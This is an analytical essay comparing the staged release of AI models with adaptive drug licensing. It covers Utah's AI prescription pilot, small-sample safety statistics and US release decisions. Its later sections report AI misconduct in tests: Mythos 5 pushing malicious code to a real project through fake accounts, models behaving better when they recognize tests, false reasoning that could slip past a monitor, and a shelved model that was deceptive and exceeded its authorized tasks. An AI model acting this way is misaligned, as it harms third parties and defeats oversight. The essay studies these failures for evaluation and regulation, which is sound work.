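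All this assumes that only approved people can get access. Anthropic had reserved Claude Mythos Preview for defenders, but in April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders was using it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group found the model with the help of leaked information about the company's practices (Fortune, 2026). They got in on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

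The central claim looks credible. Anthropic did not confirm every detail, but it did confirm that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's computer environment, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, which is reassuring but harder for outsiders to check.

The episode suggests that a closed group is larger than the list of approved customers, because it includes people who work for contractors and other suppliers. Small individual risks add up across such a group. If 50 organizations each give access to 50 people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one outsider gets in that year is about 92%. The true figures are unknown and the risk surely varies from person to person, but a developer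 that plans for no leaks is being optimistic.

How quickly someone notices unauthorized access is just as important. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, about two weeks earlier, and still had access. Unlike stolen pills, which run out, stolen access to a model lasts until someone shuts it off. Restrictions on network addresses, like those for GPT-6 Cyber, might help against some intruders but would help less against someone working inside an approved supplier.

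### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for patients in Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

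The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. Some require careful use, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, a legal category that includes many addictive drugs.

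Patients first verify their identity and submit a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares this with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. The AI then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician for review.

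Human review becomes less strict in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by licensed physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic's founders described the review differently to Fortune (2026) in January, saying that the first 250 renewals in each category of medication are reviewed, then a 10% sample. The state's April description matches the agreement, which the parties can change only in writing.

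Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Finding none among another 1,000 patients would lower that limit to about 0.24%. By then, however, physicians review prescriptions after they have gone out, so a patient may have taken the wrong drug before a doctor notices.

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended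 renewals. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor overly cautious.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first reviewer questioned six or seven of these, and about two had neither reviewer's support. The 97% figure is rather generous, because a renewal needed only one doctor's approval to count. A more basic weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement can't show whether the AI failed to ask something important. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review.

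Doctronic had earlier advertised 99.2% agreement with human clinicians, based on treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. The pilot involved a different task, so its 91% does not show that the system got worse. Because results can differ between tasks, a regulator should ask for results on the task it is licensing.

About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

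### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licenses, asked for an immediate suspension on April 20. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on medical grounds that renewals are less routine than they appear, because someone has to decide each time whether the dose still suits the patient and whether a better treatment exists. Patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years.

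The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), argued that the pilot was already as safe as ordinary care because a doctor checked every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it barely addresses the later phases, which are the reason for having a pilot. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

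Critics also dispute who should be in charge. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw Utah's program. The state consulted medical specialists before the launch, and State of Utah slides list clinicians in an advisory group. Federal law is another open question. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, but Doctronic's executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought its permission. They consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen questioned the pilot's legality and efficacy, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal and ethical?*.

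The pilot also weakens the independence that makes the medical chain useful. Doctronic runs the AI, and its physicians review the decisions and take the difficult cases. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in the later phases a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber, even though the AI decides alone. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may never learn of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) explains that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends the data to Surescripts, where connected medical record systems can find it. The pharmacist remains independent but has much less information about the patient than a family doctor would. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing medical record, which would restore some of that missing information.

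Utah has admitted more companies. An agreement with Legion covers psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce again requires physicians to review the first 250 requests. Legion's AI may not renew antipsychotics, and it must pass a patient to a human if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October there were also pilots with Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

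### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Utah in effect gave an AI some of a doctor's powers by agreeing not to enforce certain rules. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) had already proposed doing this more systematically, by licensing medical AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying a lesion on a scan. Bressman and colleagues argue that device clearance does not suit generative AI, which can do many different things.

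Under one proposed plan, an AI would first pass tests of defined skills and then work under supervision in selected health systems, much like a medical resident. Its license would set a scope of practice: the functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much independence. For example, it might be allowed to interpret certain images of adult patients, with a clinician confirming each result. Each hospital could set narrower limits than the license does, as hospitals already do with surgeons. The AI would repeat updated tests every year, and a board would handle complaints.

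The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for harm under a restricted license or from a high-risk function, and the developer would become liable as the AI acted more on its own. This would improve on Utah's agreement with Doctronic. That agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, considered it unclear how far Doctronic would be liable for injuries caused by its AI.

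A scope of practice is close to what adaptive licensing needs, because a regulator can widen it one function or one group of patients at a time. I am less sure about the comparison with human training. An examination tests only a small part of what a doctor knows, but examiners have long experience of how people who pass it behave at work. They have much less experience with AI, whose mistakes can be strange and uneven. A bad doctor harms only their own patients, while every copy of a model may repeat the same mistake, but a correction can also reach all the copies at once.

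The plan would be hardest to extend beyond medicine and similar professions. An unlicensed chatbot can write a correct prescription, but a pharmacy can refuse to fill it. The license is enforceable because someone else has to accept the AI's decision before it takes effect. Licensing could work in a similar way for an AI that transfers money or files legal documents, since banks and courts can refuse to deal with an unlicensed one. It would not work for computer code that breaks into a network, because the attacker needs nobody's approval to run it.

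## What evidence a limited release can produce

Keeping a product within its first group of users allows time to gather evidence, but that time is useful only if somebody learns enough to decide about the next group. Drug regulators learn from trials, patient registries and health records, most of which take years. AI developers can collect more data in a day than most drug trials collect in total, but they can learn much less from it about rare or deliberate harm than the volume suggests.

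### Trials, registries and health records

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to something else, such as an older drug or a dummy pill. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so the drug is the most likely explanation for a clear difference between them. Companies usually run trials in three phases. Phase 1 involves a few dozen people for several months and is mainly used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and can take two years. Phase 3 often involves several hundred to a few thousand patients and takes one to four years. More money can't shorten much of this. For example, a trial of whether a drug prevents deaths within two years can't produce a full answer until two years after the last patient joins.

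A registry records the same facts at regular intervals about patients who have a certain disease or take a certain drug. It can run for a decade or more and include people who are older or sicker than those in trials. Health records and insurance claims already exist for other reasons, so researchers can search millions of them within weeks or months. But they contain only what a clinician wrote down or billed for, and researchers can't find a drug's effects in them until patients have taken it long enough to benefit or come to harm. Regulators call findings from registries and records real-world evidence.

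The main weakness of real-world evidence is that doctors choose who gets the drug instead of assigning it at random. Suppose a new heart drug and an older one work equally well, but doctors give the new one mostly to their sickest patients. If 20 in 100 patients on the new drug die within a year, compared with 5 in 100 on the older drug, the new drug's death rate will be four times as high. Researchers can correct for this if the records show how sick each patient was, but the records often lack that information.

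### Faster data about AI

Before release, developers give a model fixed sets of questions and tasks, hire people to attack it, and watch how it handles simulated jobs. These tests take hours to weeks. After release, they have usage logs, which record users' requests and the model's answers and actions. They also receive incident reports from people who noticed something wrong, and some let outside organizations evaluate their models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers most of these methods. Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends and stays within the limits it has been given.

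Data from use can arrive within days because the model answers in seconds and the same computers log the answer. If 100 million people use a model each day, it serves 3,000 of them about every three seconds. A developer can run a cheap randomized trial by sending a random half of users to a new version and comparing the two halves that afternoon. But only outcomes recorded in the log can be measured this quickly. Finding out whether students who used the model learned less, or whether an attacker will find a flaw in the code it wrote, may take as long as discovering a drug's side effects.

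Developers can also use past conversations to predict a model's behavior before release. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* gives figures for a method of this kind, a deployment simulation that OpenAI announced in June 2026. It used about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That accuracy is impressive, but the method could not measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Behavior at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

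Reading logs is harder than collecting them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August only after they began gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This wider search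 is fairly reassuring, although it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

Logs are also easy to misread if nobody checks which safeguards were on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of their roughly 133 million exchanges, so those exchanges are not evidence that the filters worked.

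### The rule of three

If a first group of users has no serious events, the true rate may still be above zero, because a small group can avoid them by chance. A simple rule gives the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with that result.

If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of a serious event, the chance that none has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher true rate, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing an event. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the upper limits for Utah's prescription pilot came from it.

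| Users without a serious event | 95% upper limit | Events this allows among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The last column shows how many events a clean record fails to rule out, though the real number could be zero. A clean record in 3,000 patients puts the same upper limit on a drug's event rate as a clean record with 3,000 users puts on a model's. If the regulator next admits 30,000 patients, that limit allows about 30 events, but if the model goes straight from 3,000 users to a billion, it allows a million.

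A large AI developer could observe 30 million users fairly quickly, whereas no drug company could observe 30 million patients before widening a license. This difference is a good argument both for using logs and for being careful with them.

### Why the rule flatters AI

The formula treats users as independent. That is roughly true of patients, since each has a different body, but all users of an AI model use copies of the same model. Suppose 3,000 early users work at 30 banks, and the model fails only when used with certain banking software. The release has then tested about 30 setups rather than 3,000, and the upper limit is about 1 in 10 setups. A failure might also depend on something that happens to everyone at once, such as an update to a popular program. A month without the update provides no evidence about such a failure, however many people used the model.

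It does not help to count requests instead of users. A thousand similar requests from one careful engineer are not a thousand separate tests.

The formula also assumes a constant rate. No one seeks out the patients a drug will harm, but attackers search for wordings that make a model misbehave and share the ones that work. Ordinary users might stumble on such a wording once in ten billion requests, but after an attacker publishes it, the rate depends on how many people want to use it. The vetted users in a restricted release are unlikely to search for such wordings.

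Finally, the formula covers only events that somebody detects. A person who gets attack code from a model can run it on another computer, where the developer has no logs, and the request itself may look like ordinary security work. If only a tenth of serious events leave a recognizable trace, the upper limit becomes 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If no events are recorded among 3,000 users, the upper limit is then 1 in 100, or 10 million events among a billion users. Drug companies miss side effects too, but a registry follows the patients who took the drug, and they are usually the people it harms.

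For harms that logs can't reveal, researchers have to set up the situation themselves and watch.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that could also be useful for making a dangerous virus. Models already did very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but few studies had checked whether this helps people doing laboratory work.

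The trial ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

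Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Somewhat more of those with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The DNA task went badly partly because the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

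This is much better evidence than a written test provides, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virologists. But it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also split the work into simplified tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so it could not measure whether someone could manage a whole project alone.

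The trial also shows how hard it is to test AI models before they are replaced. It took only eight weeks, very quick for a randomized trial, yet two new models came out during that time and participants got access to them. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released even newer models. A drug company can use a trial's results for years because the drug stays the same, but an AI regulator would need to repeat such a trial regularly or accept that its best evidence is about older models.

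### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

An outside evaluator can check whether a developer draws reasonable conclusions from its own evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a *Risk Report* (2026) that assessed, among other risks, the danger of a model causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic judged this risk low, up from very low in February. It argued in part that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that tests had missed, and that monitoring would probably prevent the worst outcomes, but it acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

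Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access to the internal version of the report but ran no tests of their own, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

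The reason a limited release was safe matters at least as much as the safety record itself. A drug may be safe only because the dose is low, and that finding wouldn't justify approving ten times the dose. Similarly, if a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, its good record is little help in deciding whether to release a more capable one.

METR also had less to work with than a drug regulator, whose assessors can examine the trial data behind a company's claims. But in October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that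 METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Drug regulators keep trade secrets too, but a regulator who sees the secret evidence can also refuse the license, while METR can only publish its opinion, and readers have to take much of it on trust.

### Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated network. Testers had turned off the filters that block cyberattacks and had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. In 10 of 122 runs, a model had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment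 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that the challenge was nearly impossible to solve, that the instructions did not specifically forbid such methods, and that nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. The incident shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but these conditions make it a poor basis for estimating how often the model would do so for ordinary customers.

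To find the cause, the institute then replayed the attack in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). On long tasks a model relies on summaries of its earlier work, and the researchers edited one of these summaries to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. After they added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

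This is a problem for any test that consists of questions. Mythos 5 would have done well on questions about whom it was allowed to attack, but its answers would have been nearly useless for predicting what it did halfway through a difficult job.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also never tried, but its reasoning usually cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the rules, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

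The improvement in the later models may not mean that Anthropic had largely fixed the problem, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

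GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. But it still broke the rules of its task, and Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real.

### Products that recognize a test

A drug's chemical action doesn't depend on whether the person taking it is in a trial, but people who know they are in one may take their pills more faithfully or feel better because they expect to. Researchers deal with this by giving the other group a dummy pill and not telling anybody who has which. No similar method hides a test from an AI model, because the model reads the test itself and may notice that something is off.

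The nearest parallel outside AI is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators eventually caught it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Carpenter and Ezell worried that a model might learn similar behavior in training, in which case there may be no specific line of code that produces it.

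If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured rate of harm can be far too low. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of difficult real jobs, but recognizes nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of 1%. Running more tests makes that figure more precise but brings it no closer to 10%. If the model recognized every test, a million clean results would provide no more evidence about its behavior in real jobs than a single one.

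The best argument for learning from a limited release is that real users bring real work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. This doesn't solve the problem completely, because some models suggest that they are in a simulation even when they are not. A model's reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Järviniemi and colleagues mention a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning included a false justification for its actions. A limited release would need monitoring that compares a model's actions with what its user allowed, whatever reasons the model gives.

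### The FDA asks about accepting more uncertainty

On August 18, 2026, the FDA raised a similar question about medical devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images rather than choosing from fixed answers. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterward. The FDA issued the paper "for discussion purposes only", proposed no change of policy, and left open whether it would need new legal powers. The public could comment until October 19.

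Bressman and colleagues objected that the usual tests for clearing medical devices suit "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs", a phrase that RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes from their paper. Testers can check a tumor detector against scans with known answers, but no comparable set of known answers exists for a program that answers any question a patient types.

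The FDA therefore suggests requiring more evidence for riskier software. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates software on how independently it acts, from only giving information to acting entirely on its own, and on how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong answer. Software that sets insulin doses unsupervised would need far more evidence than software that explains a leaflet.

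Before sale, a device would go through what the agency calls a competency-based approach, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to the way doctors are evaluated. Benchmark tests would cover medical knowledge, analysis, safe behavior, communication and the ability to cope with unfamiliar cases, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. The developer would then confirm the results in clinical use. This confirmation is essential because Hong and colleagues and AISI both found that success on questions poorly predicted what happened in practice.

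The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it well afterward, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Eichler and colleagues proposed essentially the same trade-off for drugs. The FDA has not said that it will accept this trade-off, and its decision should depend heavily on how good the monitoring is.

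Suppose 300 patients use a device without a serious error before it goes on sale. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the rate of serious errors. The FDA then lets 3,000 more patients use it under monitoring, and again nobody reports a serious error. If the monitoring catches every error, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,100. If it catches one in ten, the limit falls only to 1 in 200. Patients are less able than doctors to recognize a wrong answer, so a device that patients use alone needs somebody else to check a sample of its answers and find out what happened to the people who relied on them. The FDA would also have to make sure that companies do this.

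The agency can look for harm from a medical device in patients' records, because most of that harm falls on patients. But if someone uses a general-purpose model to attack a hospital, nobody may ever learn which model it was. For harm like that, a promise of monitoring is a weak reason to accept more uncertainty at the start.

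## Deciding when to widen access

Someone has to decide whether the first users' results are good enough to extend a license to a larger group, and then defend the decision to the company and the public. Drug regulators have a settled routine for this. In the summer of 2026 the US government made several similar decisions about AI models, most of them before it had finished writing a procedure.

### How a medicine's license grows

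A company that wants to widen a license usually asks the regulator years in advance what evidence the change would require. EMA calls this scientific advice. The company proposes a trial, and the agency comments on which patients should take part, what the company should compare the drug with and which result would count as success. The advice doesn't legally bind either side, but a company that follows it is less likely to run a trial that the agency later finds inadequate.

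Naming the main result beforehand guards against mistaking luck for a benefit. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one apparent improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company could therefore usually find a favorable outcome if it were allowed to choose afterwards. A regulator with the same freedom would be tempted to choose an outcome that justified withholding approval, because some outcome always remains uncertain and the public blames regulators more for harmful drugs than for late ones.

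After the trial, the company applies to change the license and submits the data. EMA's expert committee normally has up to 90 days to assess a new indication, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission then makes the legally binding decision. In the United States, the company files a supplement to its original application, and the FDA aims to decide in about ten months, or six for a priority case.

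The committee can also grant less than the company wants. Suppose a drug for scarred lungs halves deaths among moderately ill patients, but hardly anyone with kidney disease took part in the trial. The committee could add the moderately ill to the license and leave out those with kidney disease until somebody has tested the drug on them.

EMA publishes the committee's assessment for both approvals and refusals, including the trial results, their weaknesses, the reasons for the decision and dissenting members' views. A company that disagrees with the committee has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days to explain its grounds. Different assessors then lead a second review of the same data, which takes up to 60 days. The company can also go to court after the final decision, while patients who want the drug sooner have no comparable right to challenge decisions.

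None of this makes widening automatic. The advance plan settles which data the committee will see, and the committee still has to judge them.

### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about eight weeks after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

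The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefense. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

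The order therefore describes two stages, government access and then trusted partners. It doesn't specify when the public may get a covered model, who decides this or what evidence the decision requires. The framework may be meant to settle these questions, or developers may be expected to keep making the decision themselves. The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

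### Restrictions in June, clearance in July

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version with more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public only days earlier. The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell who was a foreign national.

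The department's reasons were disputed from the start. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former chief security officer at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action had "any factual basis". Stamos was also the product chief of an AI security company, which may have given him an interest in access to strong models. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress from both parties asked the department to explain by June 26 which standards, criteria and "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied and how it would use them in future.

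On that day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in a letter to Anthropic that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

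It could be sensible to restore Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, to a small group of defenders while the public waits for Fable 5, even though the order looks odd. A drug regulator might do something similar. Hospitals use strong opioids that no pharmacy sells over the counter, because the patients need them more and the staff can control them better. If the government reasoned this way, it could easily have said so.

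OpenAI gave two reasons for the limited release of GPT-5.6. One was the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". He wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, which suggests that the request was decisive. The other reason was OpenAI's own uncertainty: the company said GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking and did not cross its internal risk threshold, but could pose unforeseen risks, especially when people combined it with other tools.

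It is also unclear how much say the government had in choosing the customers. O'Brien reports that the administration approved them, but OpenAI's announcement described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that officials received a list.

On July 8, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Even if none of the 20 customers had a serious problem in those 12 days, the rate among similar customers could still be as high as about one in seven, by the rule of three. The preview was nearly worthless as a trial of what would happen with the public, though it may have been useful for other things, such as giving government testers more time or letting defenders start on repairs.

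Fable 5 later returned to general users as well. No published federal standard explains why it was too dangerous for them in June and acceptable afterwards.

### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, about when the order's 60 days ran out. An official confirmed this to CBS News but did not describe the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News.

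The framework remained unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

The June decisions came before the framework existed. Later decisions may follow it closely, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

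### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

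This decision came with a clearer reason than the government had given for its restrictions in June or its clearance in July. The public learned what kind of test the model had failed and roughly how. OpenAI also gave up revenue by waiting, which makes the explanation more believable.

The case also shows a gap in the executive order. The classified tests measure advanced cyber capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed on deception and on following its instructions. A model could behave much worse than its predecessor and still get the same score on a test of hacking skill. The government might look at such behavior during its 30 days of access, but the order doesn't require it to.

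Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own standards. They had no right to see the results, and another developer with the same results could have released the model.

### Compared with a drug license

The largest difference from adaptive licensing is the lack of a plan for widening access. A drug company with a first license knows which trial it has to run to reach the next group of patients. OpenAI told its customers on June 26 that it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks", but O'Brien's report mentions no test that the model or its users had to pass first. Anthropic was even less able to plan, since the export controls arrived after the release. Drug regulators also sometimes suspend a medicine quickly and examine the evidence afterwards, but they then publish their findings.

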